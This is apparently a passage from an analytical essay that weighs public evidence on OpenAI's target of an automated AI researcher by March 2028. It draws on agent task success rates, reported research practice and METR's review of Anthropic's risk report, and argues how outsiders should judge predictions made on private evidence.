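| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

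These figures allow a very rough version of a comparable task assessment. Between March and October, the odds of success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by a factor of 3.6. If they kept rising at that rate for the 17 months to March 2028, agents would succeed at about 92 per cent of such tasks.

Research projects take much longer than eight hours. In October, agents' odds of success were 37 per cent lower on the longer group of tasks than on the group half as long. A month's work is about five doublings longer than a five-hour task. If each doubling lowered the odds by the same 37 per cent, agents would succeed at about 55 per cent of month-long tasks by March 2028. If each doubling halved the odds, as it did between the two groups in March 2026, they would succeed at 27 per cent.

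Both results are more favourable to OpenAI than the starting chance of 10 per cent, so the public evidence is not all against the date. But they are not chances of meeting the date, and the calculation is extremely fragile. It extends a pattern from two groups of tasks across five doublings that nobody has measured, and assumes that progress seen over seven months will continue for another 17. OpenAI also warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. If researchers have learned what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents.

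A month of research also requires deciding what is worth trying, and the evidence about this is mostly discouraging for the target. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. Some said agents lacked "research taste", while another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

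There is little sign yet that this work by agents has made OpenAI's models improve much faster. TechRadar reports that they gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's own capabilities index from August 2025, while Epoch AI had measured gains of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, so even that small difference may not reflect faster improvement. A slowdown for safety reasons could delay the target further. Kahn quotes Pachocki as expecting progress to be "increasingly" limited by how confident developers are that they can monitor their systems.

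OpenAI's headline success rates only cover tasks of up to eight hours, and the company has not set a public threshold for calling a system an automated researcher. The most useful missing figure would be a success rate for whole projects. OpenAI could choose fifty recent projects at random, give agents the original questions, and have researchers who don't know who did the work judge whether the results are usable. It would also help if outsiders checked the grading, much as METR reviewed Anthropic in 2026.

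Rapid improvement in 2026 would be expected if OpenAI were going to meet its target, but it would also be fairly likely if the system were coming in 2030. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable, which raises the chance from 10 to 18 per cent. Ratios from 1 to 5 give a range of 10 to 36 per cent. So the target has some grounding in public evidence but is still unlikely to be met in its original sense. Most of that grounding is recent, since OpenAI published its first report on research acceleration more than ten months after it named the date.

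### When outsiders can't see the evidence

Tests sometimes become too easy to show whether a prediction is on track. A model that solves nearly every task on a test has reached at least the level it tests, which refutes anyone who says the model is nowhere near that level, but the result doesn't show how much further the model can go. METR's longest time horizons, for example, can't show that a prediction is on track if it depends on AI doing month-long work by a given date.

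A company may have a great deal of private evidence and still not know whether its predicted date is realistic. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from its report had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together.

Public statements can also be a poor guide to what a company knows. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report, as Brinsa quotes it, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", while the public version said that the speed-up was not yet that large. METR read both versions, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only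 the public version would have had less reason to find this plausible.

A base rate calculated from insiders' promises already includes the value of their inside knowledge, so raising the estimate because "they must know something" counts that knowledge twice. The blogger thezvi, writing about METR's report, argues that outsiders should give more weight to what insiders say because insiders have seen the data. He writes that people inside the laboratories had been warning that progress was fast, and he found it odd that others were surprised when METR confirmed it. He was right in this case, but the executives who promised driverless cars had private data too. It would be fair to raise the estimate for an insider whose information was unusually good, or after an independent reviewer had seen the data and agreed.

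Outsiders therefore need two separate terms. A prediction is *unsupported on public evidence* if nothing published makes the date more credible than the base rate. It is *unfounded* if the author had no good reason for it, which an outsider can't show without knowing the author's reasons.

| What outsiders can see | What they can fairly say |
|---|---|
| Only the date | Unsupported on public evidence |
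| Top marks on a test that has become too easy | Partly supported, remaining distance unknown |
| A reviewer's favourable conclusion without the data | Supported, for those who trust the reviewer |
| Progress much slower than the date requires | Public evidence is against it |
| Internal documents or an admission showing that the author had no basis for the date | Unfounded |

Musk's prediction in April 2026 was close to the case in the last row. He gave a date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars and said that he was guessing. Most speakers don't say whether their dates are guesses.

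Companies sometimes have good reasons for keeping evidence secret. Anthropic, for example, doesn't want to help other developers go faster, but that is a much better reason to withhold training methods than results. A company could publish how often its agents complete a randomly chosen project without revealing how it trained them. If it keeps repeating a predicted date but never publishes such a figure, that is weak evidence that the figure is disappointing.
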